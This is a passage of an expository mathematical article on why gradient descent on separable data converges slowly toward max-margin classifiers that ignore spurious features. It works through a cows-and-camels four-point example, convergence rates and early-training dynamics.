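# Implicit bias of gradient descent toward invariant classifiers, and why convergence is slow

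## Invariant and spurious features, and what gradient descent is asked to do

A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an input, and training adjusts the rule's numerical parameters until it labels a set of examples well. The standard method, gradient descent, adjusts these parameters in many small steps, each meant to lower a measure of error called the loss. Often many rules fit the training examples perfectly. The implicit bias of a training method is its tendency to arrive at one of these rules rather than another, although nothing in the loss singles out that rule.

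In one much-studied case, inputs contain two clues to the label, one that is reliable everywhere and one that merely correlated with the label in the training examples. On some data of this kind, gradient descent tends toward a rule that uses only the reliable clue, but so slowly that the unreliable clue keeps some influence for any realistic training time.

### Cows on grass, camels on sand

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) popularized the usual illustration, a thought experiment in which an image classifier is trained to tell cows from camels. Most of the cow pictures come from green pastures and most of the camel pictures from deserts. The classifier learns to label green landscapes "cow" and beige ones "camel", so it fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches.

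The camel example is hypothetical, but *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports a real failure with cows. A commercial recognition service labelled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included water, beach and seashore, but not cow. The paper's main study used pictures from automatic wildlife cameras. A classifier mislabelled 19% of animal pictures from camera sites it had trained on and 41% of those from new sites in the same region. Cropping the pictures to the animal lowered these error rates to 8% and 20%, but a gap remained, so scenery is probably not the only cause.

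The shape of the animal is an *invariant feature*, an input feature whose relation to the label is the same in training and in every test setting. The background is a *spurious feature*, one that correlates with the label in training but whose correlation can change at test time. The training pictures fall into a *majority group*, where the background agrees with the label (cows on grass, camels on sand), and a *minority group*, where it disagrees. The fraction of training pictures in the majority group is p, which ranges from 0.5 (no correlation) up to but not including 1. A test-time shift is any change in how backgrounds are paired with animals. In the worst case, every cow stands on sand and every camel on grass.

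The vocabulary varies. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, call invariant features "core". Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, avoid the word "spurious", arguing that a feature caused by the label is not spuriously correlated with it. In May 2026, *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* noted that the field still had no unified formal definition of such features.

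### Linear classifiers, margins and losses

Most of the exact theory concerns *linear classifiers*, the simplest kind. A list of numbers $x$ represents each input, and the label $y$ is +1 (cow) or −1 (camel). A linear classifier has a list of weights $w$, one for each number in $x$. It computes the weighted sum $w \cdot x$ and predicts the sign of the result. This divides the space of inputs in two with a flat boundary.

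The *margin* of a training point is $y\,(w \cdot x)$. It is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. Dividing it by the length of the weight vector $\|w\|$ gives the point's signed distance from the boundary. The data are *linearly separable* if some linear classifier gets every training point right. Usually many classifiers do, and the *max-margin classifier* is the one whose boundary is farthest from its nearest training point.

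Training by *empirical risk minimisation* means choosing weights that make the average loss over the training points small. Counting mistakes would be the obvious loss, but a count changes in jumps and so gives gradient descent no slope to follow. Two smooth substitutes are standard. For a point with margin m,

$$\ell_{\exp}(m) = e^{-m}, \qquad \ell_{\log}(m) = \ln(1 + e^{-m}).$$

At margin 0 the exponential loss is 1 and the logistic loss is about 0.69. At margin 5 both are about 0.0067, and beyond that they are nearly identical. In practice people use the logistic loss and its extension to many classes, cross-entropy, but the exponential loss is easier to solve by hand.

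Neither loss ever reaches zero. When weights classify separable data correctly, doubling them doubles every margin and lowers the loss without changing any prediction, so no finite set of weights minimizes the loss. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) starts from this observation. The loss approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit, and it does so along every direction that separates the data. Predictions depend only on the direction of the weights, and the goal of zero loss does not determine which separating direction gradient descent will find.

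Gradient descent repeats the step

$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \eta\, \nabla L(w_k),$$

where $L$ is the average loss, $\nabla L$ its gradient (the direction of steepest increase) and $\eta$ the learning rate, a small positive number. Shrinking the steps toward zero gives *gradient flow*, the smooth path $dw/dt = -\nabla L(w)$, which is far easier to analyse. Its time t corresponds to the learning rate times the number of steps: a million steps at a learning rate of 0.001 come to t = 1,000.

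### The four-point example

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, reduced the cow and camel problem to two numbers per picture. The invariant feature simply equals the label, $x_{\text{inv}} = y$. The spurious feature has size B and takes the value $yB$ with probability p and $-yB$ otherwise. If half the animals are cows, the training distribution is:

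| Picture | Label y | $x_{\text{inv}}$ | $x_{\text{sp}}$ | Share of training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | +1 | +1 | +B | p/2 |
| Camel on sand | −1 | −1 | −B | p/2 |
| Cow on sand | +1 | +1 | −B | (1 − p)/2 |
| Camel on grass | −1 | −1 | +B | (1 − p)/2 |

The four points are really two. The loss depends on a training point only through $y\,(w \cdot x)$, which equals $w \cdot (yx)$, so nothing changes if one multiplies each input by its label and then treats every label as +1. (Soudry and colleagues use the same device.) A cow on grass stays at (1, B). A camel on sand moves from (−1, −B) to (1, B) and lands on top of it. Both minority pictures end up at (1, −B). What remains is the point (1, B) with weight p and the point (1, −B) with weight 1 − p, and the average loss is

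$$L(w) = p\,\ell(w_{\text{inv}} + B w_{\text{sp}}) + (1-p)\,\ell(w_{\text{inv}} - B w_{\text{sp}}).$$

The proportion of cows to camels has dropped out.

The formula contains the two margins, $w_{\text{inv}} + B w_{\text{sp}}$ for the majority and $w_{\text{inv}} - B w_{\text{sp}}$ for the minority. Both are positive exactly when $w_{\text{inv}}$ exceeds $B|w_{\text{sp}}|$. The *spurious ratio* $B w_{\text{sp}} / w_{\text{inv}}$ measures the background's influence as the spurious part of the output relative to the invariant part. A ratio of 0 means the classifier ignores the background. With $w_{\text{inv}}$ positive, any ratio strictly between −1 and 1 gives zero training error, and the loss then goes to zero as the weights grow.

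In this example, a classifier with zero training error still gets all four points right when the correlation is reversed at test time, even if its ratio is nonzero, because the reversal only changes how often each point appears. But with a nonzero ratio, moving a cow from grass to sand lowers its margin by $2Bw_{\text{sp}}$. The prediction flips if the misleading background is more than 4 times its training strength $B$ for a ratio of 0.25, or more than 1.25 times $B$ for a ratio of 0.8. In richer data, where some animals are harder to recognise by shape than others, the hard ones flip first, and the background doesn't need to be unusually strong. *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent* (2026) uses the same loss of margin, twice the leftover spurious weight, to measure the harm in a similar toy problem with an animal-shape feature and a background cue.

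### Why would a trained classifier use the background at all?

In the four-point example, the invariant feature alone gives zero error in training and in every test setting. The same seems true of many real tasks. Sagawa and colleagues used two standard ones. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The bird's body determines the label, but the background usually matches the bird. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. The hair determines the label, but its colour correlates with gender. Sagawa and colleagues found that ordinary empirical risk minimisation still gave high error on the worst group of test images, whether the models were small or large. Nagarajan and colleagues asked why. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, later asked the same question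 about what they call a "perfect stable feature", using nearly the same dataset with extra coordinates of pure noise.

The older answer is that the invariant feature is noisy, so that a good predictor *should* use both. Suppose that each feature equals the label plus independent Gaussian noise, with variance $\sigma_{\text{inv}}^2$ for the invariant feature and $\sigma_{\text{sp}}^2$ for the spurious one, and that the two labels are equally common. For a single feature with variance $\sigma^2$, the log of the odds in favour of y = +1 is

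$$\frac{(x+1)^2 - (x-1)^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{2x}{\sigma^2}.$$

Independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale, so the best possible classifier takes the sign of $x_{\text{inv}}/\sigma_{\text{inv}}^2 + x_{\text{sp}}/\sigma_{\text{sp}}^2$. Its weights are inverse variances, which agrees with Rosenfeld and colleagues' general formula. (Nagarajan and colleagues print $1/\sigma$ in their appendix, but the calculation gives $1/\sigma^2$.) With standard deviations of 1 and 2, the invariant feature gets four times the weight of the spurious one. On data like the training data, a classifier that uses both features is right about 87% of the time, against 84% for one that uses the invariant feature alone, so minimising training loss favours using both.

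Several well-known examples work this way. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs one in which the dependable feature matches the label only about 95% of the time, while the average of many weak features is right more than 99% of the time. It proves that any classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% accuracy once an adversary shifts the weak features. In a regression example from Arjovsky and colleagues, a cause $X_1$ produces Y with noise of variance 10, and Y produces an effect $X_2$ with noise of variance 1. The least-squares predictor of Y puts a coefficient of 0.91 on the effect and 0.09 on the cause. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related trade-off, in which using the spurious feature can improve performance on data from the training distribution.

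But this explanation depends on noise in the invariant feature. As $\sigma_{\text{inv}}$ approaches zero, the invariant feature's weight becomes much larger than the other's. The four-point example has no noise, so the background adds no information about the label once the shape is known. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) requires a spurious feature to carry information about the label during training that the core feature lacks. By that definition, the background here would not count as spurious.

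A second explanation is that networks tend to learn simple features. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which two features each predict the label perfectly, but one needs only a single straight cut while the other needs a boundary made of several pieces. Their networks used the simple feature and ignored the complicated one. The same may well happen with many photographs. But simplicity cannot explain trouble in the four-point example, where a single cut suffices for the shape and no cut on the background gets the minority right.

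### Five conditions for an easy task

To rule out such explanations, Nagarajan and colleagues studied only what they call "easy-to-learn" tasks. These tasks satisfy five conditions, each of which removes one way for a classifier to fail.

1. The invariant features determine the label without error in every setting. This rules out the noisy-feature explanation.
2. The invariant features have the same distribution in every setting. Otherwise the test could simply contain harder animals. If the true boundary lies at −0.5 but the training points all sit at ±2 and ±3, a max-margin classifier puts its boundary at 0 and mislabels a positive test point at −0.4, with no background involved.
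3. Within each class, the spurious feature is independent of the invariant ones: knowing that a camel stands on grass reveals nothing about its shape. Without this, the two features could satisfy $x_{\text{inv}} + x_{\text{sp}} = 1$ for every positive point and −1 for every negative one, and the max-margin boundary would run parallel to those two lines and so use both features.
4. The spurious feature is a single number that takes only the values +B and −B in training. Given hundreds of weakly correlated background features instead, their sum would very probably separate the training data by itself, and the max-margin classifier would give it weight. (At test time the feature may take other values.)
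5. The classifier receives the invariant and spurious features as separate coordinates. Suppose it received $x_{\text{inv}}$ and the sum $x_{\text{inv}} + x_{\text{sp}}$, with $x_{\text{inv}} = y$ and $x_{\text{sp}} = \pm 0.5$. The sum always has the right sign, so the max-margin classifier uses it and takes in the spurious part along with it. A mere rotation of the coordinates does no harm.

A max-margin classifier can still lose accuracy under these five conditions when the background changes. Nagarajan and colleagues tested this by training a linear classifier to separate the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. They expanded each image into enough random features to make the classes separable and added one coordinate of ±B as the "background", so the task met all five conditions. When they completely reversed the background at test time, the max-margin classifier's accuracy got steadily worse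 as the training correlation rose.

The four-point example meets the same conditions, and its max-margin classifier, which gradient descent approaches in the limit, gives the background no weight for any p below 1. Nagarajan and colleagues therefore distinguish two sources of failure. *Geometric skew* is a difference in how hard the two groups are to separate by invariant features. It affects the max-margin classifier itself and explains the failure on the digits. *Statistical skew* is an imbalance in the number of majority and minority points, and it affects gradient descent stopped at a finite time. The four-point example has only statistical skew, so any weight its background gains from an unbiased start depends on how training begins and how long it runs.

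## Why gradient descent on separable data turns toward the max-margin classifier

Soudry and colleagues proved that when gradient descent is run on separable data with the exponential or logistic loss, the direction of the weights converges to that of the max-margin classifier from any starting point. Lowering the loss does not require this change of direction, because once the weights separate the data, scaling them up also lowers the loss.

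As in the four-point example, let $x_n$ be the n-th of N inputs multiplied by its label, so the margin of point n is $w \cdot x_n$.

### The weights never stop growing

With the exponential loss, the direction of descent is

$$-\nabla L(w) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} e^{-w \cdot x_n}\, x_n.$$

Each training point pulls the weights toward itself, with a strength that falls exponentially as its margin grows. Now take any vector v that separates the data. Its inner product with this sum is

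$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_n e^{-w \cdot x_n}\,(v \cdot x_n),$$

which is positive because every term is positive. So the gradient is never zero at finite weights. In the four-point example one can take v = (1, 0), and the inner product is then the rate at which $w_{\text{inv}}$ grows. The invariant weight rises throughout training.

Yet the gradient must tend to zero. If the loss is smooth and the steps are small enough, each step lowers the loss by at least a fixed multiple of the gradient's squared length. The loss starts at a finite value and cannot fall below zero, so these squared lengths have a finite sum and must tend to zero. The inner product with v then tends to zero as well. Since it is a sum of positive terms, every factor $e^{-w \cdot x_n}$ must also tend to zero, so every margin grows without limit. It follows that the weights grow without limit and the loss tends to zero.

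As the weight vector grows, any finite starting vector becomes a negligible part of it, so the starting point eventually stops mattering. The squared loss, by contrast, usually has many finite solutions when there are more weights than examples, and the one that gradient descent reaches depends on where it starts.

### The closest points take over

Suppose for now that the direction of the weights settles, and let g be the length of the weight vector. A point at distance d from the boundary then has margin gd and pulls with strength $e^{-gd}$. A point at distance 1.5 pulls with 8% of the strength of a point at distance 1 when g is 5, 0.7% when g is 10, and less than 0.005% when g is 20. Once g passes about 28, even a million points at distance 1.5 together pull less strongly than a single point at distance 1.

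In the limit, only the points nearest the boundary, called the *support vectors*, affect the gradient's direction. The logistic loss gives the same result because its slope at a large margin m is almost exactly $-e^{-m}$. A loss with a heavier tail may not give this result. If the loss fell off as $1/m^2$, the farther point would still contribute about 30% as much to the gradient as the nearer one, however large the weights became.

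The weight vector is the sum of its starting value and all the pulls so far. The starting value and the early pulls are finite, while the total is infinite, so the limiting direction must be a combination of support vectors with coefficients that are zero or positive. Scale this direction so that its smallest margin is 1 and call the result $\hat w$. It satisfies

$$\hat w = \sum_n \alpha_n x_n, \qquad \alpha_n \ge 0, \qquad \hat w \cdot x_n \ge 1, \qquad \alpha_n = 0 \ \text{ unless } \ \hat w \cdot x_n = 1.$$

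These are the optimality (Karush–Kuhn–Tucker) conditions of the *hard-margin support vector machine*, which finds the shortest $w$ with $w \cdot x_n \ge 1$ for every $n$. When the smallest margin is 1, the nearest point lies at distance $1/\|w\|$ from the boundary, so the shortest such $w$ is the max-margin classifier.

It takes one line to see that the conditions are sufficient. Let v be any other vector whose margins are all at least 1. Then

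$$v \cdot \hat w = \sum_n \alpha_n\,(v \cdot x_n) \;\ge\; \sum_n \alpha_n \;=\; \sum_n \alpha_n\,(\hat w \cdot x_n) \;=\; \|\hat w\|^2,$$

so v reaches at least as far as $\hat w$ in the direction of $\hat w$, and cannot be shorter.

### The theorem and its conditions

The sketch assumed that the direction settles down. The theorem of Soudry and colleagues removes that assumption and also says how fast the weights grow:

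$$w(t) = \hat w \ln t + \rho(t),$$

where the residual $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost every dataset. The result needs separable data and a smooth loss that decreases to zero, with a slope that decays like $e^{-m}$. The loss need not be convex. The starting point can be anything. The learning rate must be small enough for the loss to fall at every step, which isn't very restrictive: for the four-point example with the logistic loss, B = 1 and p = 0.9, any rate below about 4.4 will do.

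The weights grow logarithmically because that rate matches the support vectors' contribution to the gradient. If the weights are $\hat w \ln t$, a support vector has margin $\ln t$ and contributes to the gradient with coefficient $1/t$, which is the derivative of $\ln t$. Any other point has margin $\theta \ln t$ for some $\theta > 1$, so its coefficient is $t^{-\theta}$, and its total contribution over all remaining time is finite.

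For gradient flow with the exponential loss, a short calculation turns this into a proof. (It uses the sum of the losses. Using the average only rescales time, which shifts $\ln t$ by a constant.) Choose a fixed vector $\tilde w$ with $e^{-\tilde w \cdot x_n} = \alpha_n$ for every support vector, and let $r = w - \hat w \ln t - \tilde w$ be what the formula leaves unexplained. Then

$$\frac{1}{2}\frac{d}{dt}\|r\|^2 = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{\text{support}} \alpha_n \left(e^{-x_n \cdot r} - 1\right)(x_n \cdot r) \;+\; \sum_{\text{others}} t^{-\hat w \cdot x_n}\, e^{-\tilde w \cdot x_n}\, e^{-x_n \cdot r}\,(x_n \cdot r).$$

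In the sum over support vectors, no term is positive, because $e^{-z} - 1$ and $z$ never have the same sign. In the sum over the other points, $z e^{-z}$ is at most 1, so this sum is at most a constant times $t^{-\theta}$, where θ is now the smallest margin among those points under $\hat w$. The integral of that bound is finite, so the length of r stays bounded, and so does the residual.

The choice of $\tilde w$ fails if some support vector has the coefficient $\alpha_n = 0$, since no finite exponential equals zero. Such datasets are called degenerate. One example is the pair of points (1, 0) and (1, 1). Both have margin 1 under the max-margin solution (1, 0), but that solution equals the first point, so the second has coefficient zero. The second point still contributes to the gradient, and the second weight grows roughly as $\ln \ln t$ while the first grows roughly as $\ln t$. The direction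 still converges to the max-margin direction, as it does for every separable dataset, but more slowly. At t = 1,000,000, $\ln t$ is 13.8 and $\ln \ln t$ is 2.6, so the second weight is still nearly a fifth of the first. Data drawn from a continuous distribution are degenerate with probability zero.

*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) later relaxed the step-size condition, showing that gradient descent on the logistic loss still maximizes the margin at any constant step size, even one so large that the loss goes up and down during training. Soudry and colleagues also proved a multi-class version for cross-entropy, in which gradient descent turns toward the corresponding multi-class support vector machine. Momentum made no qualitative difference in their experiments, but the Adam optimiser led to a different classifier.

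### What the four-point example converges to

The two points of the four-point example, (1, B) and (1, −B), both have margin 1 under $\hat w = (1, 0)$, and

$$(1, 0) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1, B) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1, -B).$$

The weights (1, 0) satisfy the optimality conditions, so they are the max-margin solution, and gradient descent tends toward a classifier that ignores the background. Both coefficients are positive, so the example isn't degenerate. The same result follows from the geometry, since with weights (1, c) the nearest point lies at distance $(1 - B|c|)/\sqrt{1 + c^2}$ from the boundary, which is largest when c is zero.

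The fraction p appears in the loss but not in this calculation. The majority increases the background weight at a rate proportional to $p\,e^{-m_+}$, and the minority decreases it at a rate proportional to $(1-p)\,e^{-m_-}$, where $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the two margins. At first the majority's effect is larger because it has more points. Its margin then grows larger than the minority's, which weakens its effect until the two balance at $m_+ - m_- = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, or about 2.2 for p = 0.9. This gap stays fixed while both margins keep growing, so it matters less and less for the direction, and the group imbalance affects the residual but not the limit.

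The limit is invariant because the data are symmetric. Reversing the sign of the background swaps (1, B) with (1, −B) and leaves the set of points unchanged. The support vector machine has only one solution, so the reversal must leave that solution unchanged too, which requires a background weight of zero. This holds even if only one picture in a million is from the minority. With no minority pictures at all (p = 1), only (1, B) remains, and the solution is $(1, B)/(1 + B^2)$, whose spurious ratio is $B^2$.

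Gradient descent receives two coordinates with no information about which describes the animal and which the scenery, so it cannot favour a feature for being invariant. If B = 1 and the minority point moves from (1, −1) to (2, −1), as if those animals were easier to recognise by shape, the shape still determines the label without error. But the data are no longer symmetric, and the max-margin solution becomes (2/3, 1/3), with a spurious ratio of one half.

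### Boosting, weak penalties and the path of constrained solutions

The link between exponential losses and large margins is older than this theorem. AdaBoost, a method from the 1990s, builds a classifier by adding up simple rules one at a time, which amounts to descent on the exponential loss that changes one weight per step. Soudry and colleagues point to earlier proofs that, with small enough steps, such a procedure also maximizes a margin, though one that measures the weights by the sum of their absolute values instead of their length. The four-point example has the same solution under either measure, because adding the two constraints gives $w_{\text{inv}} \ge 1$, so (1, 0) also has the smallest sum.

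An explicit penalty can also produce the max-margin direction. In 2004 Rosset and colleagues showed that if w minimizes the loss plus λ times its squared length (they also studied other measures of size), its direction tends to the max-margin direction as λ goes to zero. A penalty that stays above zero generally gives a different direction. In the four-point example with p above one half, it leaves some weight on the background because it keeps the weights at a finite length, where the majority's greater numbers still affect the direction.

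Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression*, connected this picture to gradient descent in work parallel to that of Soudry and colleagues. They compared each iterate with the best classifier whose weight vector is no longer than the iterate, and proved that the two sequences converge to the same direction. Running gradient descent for longer therefore resembles loosening a limit on the size of the weights. Their bound on the direction error, of order $\sqrt{\ln\ln t/\ln t}$, is weaker than Soudry and colleagues' bound, but they also covered data that no linear classifier can separate.

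### A mislabelled picture and an intercept

Ji and Telgarsky showed that when the data are not separable, gradient descent follows a ray determined by the data. The examples divide uniquely into a separable part and an inseparable part. The component of the weights that affects outputs on the inseparable part converges to a finite optimum. The remaining component grows without bound, in the direction that maximizes the margin on the separable part among those that leave outputs on the inseparable part unchanged.

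In the cows and camels example, one wrong label is therefore enough to keep the limit from being invariant. If we add a picture of a cow on grass mislabelled "camel", multiplying by the label puts it at (−1, −B), directly opposite the majority, so the majority is no longer separable. With the logistic loss and k correctly labelled majority pictures, the majority margin settles at $\ln k$, about 6.9 for a thousand pictures, while the minority margin still grows without limit. Only the direction (B, −1) allows both, and its spurious ratio is −1. In the limit, the classifier uses the background as strongly as the shape, with the wrong sign. The ratio turns negative only after the minority margin exceeds the majority's 6.9, so training may well stop before then.

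Practical classifiers usually have an *intercept*, a constant b added to the weighted sum so that the boundary need not pass through the origin. People usually include it by giving every input an extra coordinate equal to 1. The theorem then applies in the enlarged space, as Soudry and colleagues note, but the limit minimizes $\|w\|^2 + b^2$, whereas the standard support vector machine minimizes $\|w\|^2$ alone, so the boundaries can differ. With one positive example at 5 and one negative example at −1 on a line, the standard machine puts its boundary halfway between them, at 2, while gradient descent tends toward a boundary at 1.

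With all four kinds of picture present, the four-point example is also symmetric between cows and camels, so the intercept becomes a negligible share of the weights and the limit still ignores the background. If the training set instead has cows on both backgrounds but camels only on sand, the max-margin solution with an intercept still uses the shape alone, but the cow on grass has coefficient zero and the dataset is degenerate. The background weight then grows forever, in proportion to $\ln \ln t$, even though its share of the weights tends to zero.

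### Why direction lags so far behind the loss

The formula for w(t) also determines the convergence rates. A rate of O(1/ln t) means the error is eventually at most a constant times $1/\ln t$. Soudry and colleagues derived the following rates.

| Quantity | Almost every separable dataset | Every separable dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the unit vectors along w(t) and ŵ | O(1/ln t) | O(ln ln t / ln t) |
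| 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them | O(1/ln² t) | O((ln ln t / ln t)²) |
| Shortfall from the largest possible margin (per unit of weight length) | O(1/ln t) | O(1/ln t) |
| Training loss | O(1/t) | O(1/t) |

The loss falls as 1/t because the support vectors have margins of about $\ln t$, and $e^{-\ln t} = 1/t$. The component of the residual along $\hat w$ changes only the length of the weights, while the perpendicular component tilts them away from $\hat w$. The perpendicular component is bounded but usually does not vanish. Its effect on the direction shrinks because the weights get longer, but their length grows only as $\ln t$.

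The simplest case shows that the logarithmic rates cannot be improved in general. Take a single training point at (1, 0), the exponential loss and gradient flow. The solution is

$$w_1(t) = \ln\!\left(t + e^{w_1(0)}\right), \qquad w_2(t) = w_2(0).$$

The second feature is zero at every training point, so gradient descent never changes its weight. If the weights start at (0, 1), the second weight is 14% of the first at t = 1,000 and 7% at t = 1,000,000, so halving this error in direction requires squaring the training time.

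The loss must become exponentially small before the weights point close to the max-margin direction. If the loss $L$ is about $1/t$ and the direction error is about $c/\ln t$, then the error is about $c/\ln(1/L)$. With $c = 1$, an error of 0.1 requires a loss of about 0.00005, and an error of 0.01 requires a loss of about $10^{-44}$. The same exponential terms determine both the loss and the gradient, so when the loss is small, the gradient is too small to turn the weights quickly. Bao (2026), in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, writes the turning speed as the component of the gradient perpendicular to the weights, divided by the norm of the weights. As training continues, the gradient shrinks and the norm grows, and both slow the turning.

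A flat training loss is therefore a poor sign that the direction has settled. The validation loss can even mislead, because it may rise while the error rate falls. If the max-margin classifier gets even one validation point wrong, the growing weights keep increasing the classifier's confidence in the wrong label, and the validation loss eventually rises at least in proportion to $\ln t$. Soudry and colleagues saw this in an image-recognition network, whose validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 between epochs 50 and 4,000 while its validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. They recommend watching the error rate instead.

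The constant in front of $1/\ln t$ can grow with the size of the dataset. For the exponential loss and a constant step size, Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Characterizing the implicit bias via a primal-dual analysis*, proved a rate of $O(\ln n / \ln t)$ for $n$ examples drawn from a continuous distribution. They also gave a dataset where this dependence on $n$ occurs, with one point at (0.1, 0) and $n - 1$ points at (0.2, 0.2). The max-margin direction is (1, 0), because the lone point is the closest to the boundary, so the limit direction gives no weight to the second feature, which all but one of the examples share. But starting from zero weights, gradient descent eventually gives that feature a weight of at least $\ln n - \ln 2$. For a thousand examples this is about 6.2, and it can become negligible only if the weight on the first feature grows.

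These rates apply to late training. In Bao's simulations, the weights turned most of the way toward the max-margin direction early on, then moved slowly. Bao proved that this rough alignment arrives much sooner than it would at the late rate. With inputs scaled to length at most 1 and a maximum margin of γ, the guarantee typically extends only to a cosine of about $\sqrt{\gamma}$ between the weights and the max-margin direction. In the four-point example with B = 1, γ is 0.71 after scaling, which gives a cosine of 0.84 and an angle of about 33 degrees. A classifier at that angle can still have a spurious ratio of 0.64.

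## How the spurious feature gains weight in the first steps

In the four-point example, the minority's share of the pictures greatly changes the path of gradient descent but not its limit. Nagarajan and colleagues attribute this to statistical skew.

Copying pictures separates statistical skew from geometric skew. If a training set has equally many majority and minority pictures, storing each majority picture ten times adds no new points, so the max-margin classifier stays the same. But the majority share p rises from 0.5 to 10/11, which changes the path gradient descent takes. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) attributes the effect of geometric skew to the finite sample and that of statistical skew to the finite number of training steps.

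### The first step from zero weights

Start with both weights at zero. Every point then has margin 0 and the same loss, so every point pulls equally hard. With the exponential loss, the direction of descent is just the average of the inputs after multiplying each by its label:

$$-\nabla L(0) = p\,(1, B) + (1-p)\,(1, -B) = \big(1,\ (2p-1)B\big).$$

After one step at learning rate η, the weights are $\eta\,(1, (2p-1)B)$. The logistic loss has slope −1/2 at margin 0 instead of −1, so its first step is half as long but in the same direction. With B = 1 and p = 0.9, the background gets 0.8 times as much weight as the shape.

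Nagarajan and colleagues call this the "(mis)step" in which gradient descent "absorbs" the spurious correlation. Each coordinate of the average measures how one feature varies with the label, regardless of the other feature. The shape is enough to predict every label, but this can affect the updates only after the first step, once the points have different losses.

The spurious ratio after this step is

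$$\frac{B\,w_{\text{sp}}}{w_{\text{inv}}} = B^2(2p-1).$$

The size B affects the starting ratio twice, because a larger feature produces a larger gradient for its weight, and the classifier then multiplies that weight by the larger feature. Gradient descent is therefore sensitive to units. Multiplying the background values by three leaves the information in the data unchanged but makes the starting ratio nine times as high. If there are equal numbers of cows and camels, rescaling each input coordinate to unit variance, a common practice, would set B to 1.

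### When the background dominates

The two margins start out growing at the rates

$$\frac{dm_+}{dt} = 1 + B^2(2p-1), \qquad \frac{dm_-}{dt} = 1 - B^2(2p-1).$$

If $B^2(2p-1)$ is below 1, both margins rise and the classifier gets all four points right as soon as training starts. The background has some influence, but the shape determines every prediction. When B = 1, the ratio starts at 2p − 1, which is always below 1, so gradient flow never misclassifies a minority point, however rare such points are.

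With B = 2 and p = 0.9, the ratio starts at 3.2. The majority margin rises at rate 4.2 and the minority margin falls at rate 2.2, so the classifier labels every picture by its background, and its training error is 10%, the minority's share. The spurious feature dominates early training in this sense exactly when B exceeds $1/\sqrt{2p-1}$, which is 1.12 for p = 0.9 and 2.24 for p = 0.6.

The same condition appears in work on neural networks. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) analyses very wide networks, using an approximation in which they train like linear models. It gives the invariant and spurious features separate strengths and proves that the minority's expected loss first rises if the spurious strength times (2p − 1) exceeds the invariant strength. In the four-point example the strengths are B² and 1. In a second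 version of the model each picture has its own strengths, so the first step can lower the loss on a minority picture with an easily recognised animal and a faint background while raising it on another minority picture.

Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, studied two-layer networks with the squared loss. Early in training, the spurious part of the output grows in proportion to the squared size of the feature times the difference in group sizes. Put the four-point numbers into their formula and the ratio is again $B^2(2p-1)$. (With a harder invariant feature, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved that a two-layer network learns the spurious feature first.)

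Accuracy on rare examples can also drop early in training when one class is much smaller than the others. *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance* (2022) calls this the "minority initial drop". The rare examples there share a label, while those in the four-point example share a mismatch between label and background. In both cases, the larger group controls the first steps.

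### The minority pushes back

Once the margins differ, so do the losses. The exponential loss makes the rest easy to follow, because it splits into a product:

$$L(w) = e^{-w_{\text{inv}}}\left[\,p\,e^{-B w_{\text{sp}}} + (1-p)\,e^{B w_{\text{sp}}}\right].$$

The bracket depends only on the background weight. It is smallest at the balance point described earlier, where the two margins differ by $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. Since they differ by $2Bw_{\text{sp}}$, the background weight there is

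$$w_{\text{sp}}^* = \frac{1}{2B}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The factor $e^{-w_{\text{inv}}}$ changes how fast the background weight moves but not the value it moves toward. Gradient flow therefore raises $w_{\text{sp}}$ from zero toward $w_{\text{sp}}^*$ and never past it, since a continuous descent in one dimension cannot cross a minimum. For p = 0.9, $w_{\text{sp}}^*$ is 1.10 when B = 1 and 0.55 when B = 2.

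The exponential loss would give the background this same weight if the background were the only feature, so learning the shape doesn't lower it. A fully reliable feature makes an unreliable one unnecessary for prediction, but under this loss it only slows the growth of the unreliable feature's weight.

Nagarajan and colleagues proved the same upper bound for richer data that meet their five conditions, provided the invariant features have the same distribution in the majority and the minority. The average of $e^{-w_{\text{inv}} \cdot x_{\text{inv}}}$ then replaces $e^{-w_{\text{inv}}}$, and the bracket is unchanged.

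Ordinary gradient descent takes finite steps, so it can overshoot the ceiling. The first step does so if $\eta B^2 (2p-1)$ exceeds $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. For p = 0.9, this happens at learning rates above 0.34 when B = 2 and above 0.014 when B = 10. The minority's pull is then stronger than the majority's, and later steps have to bring the weight back down.

### What the size of the feature changes

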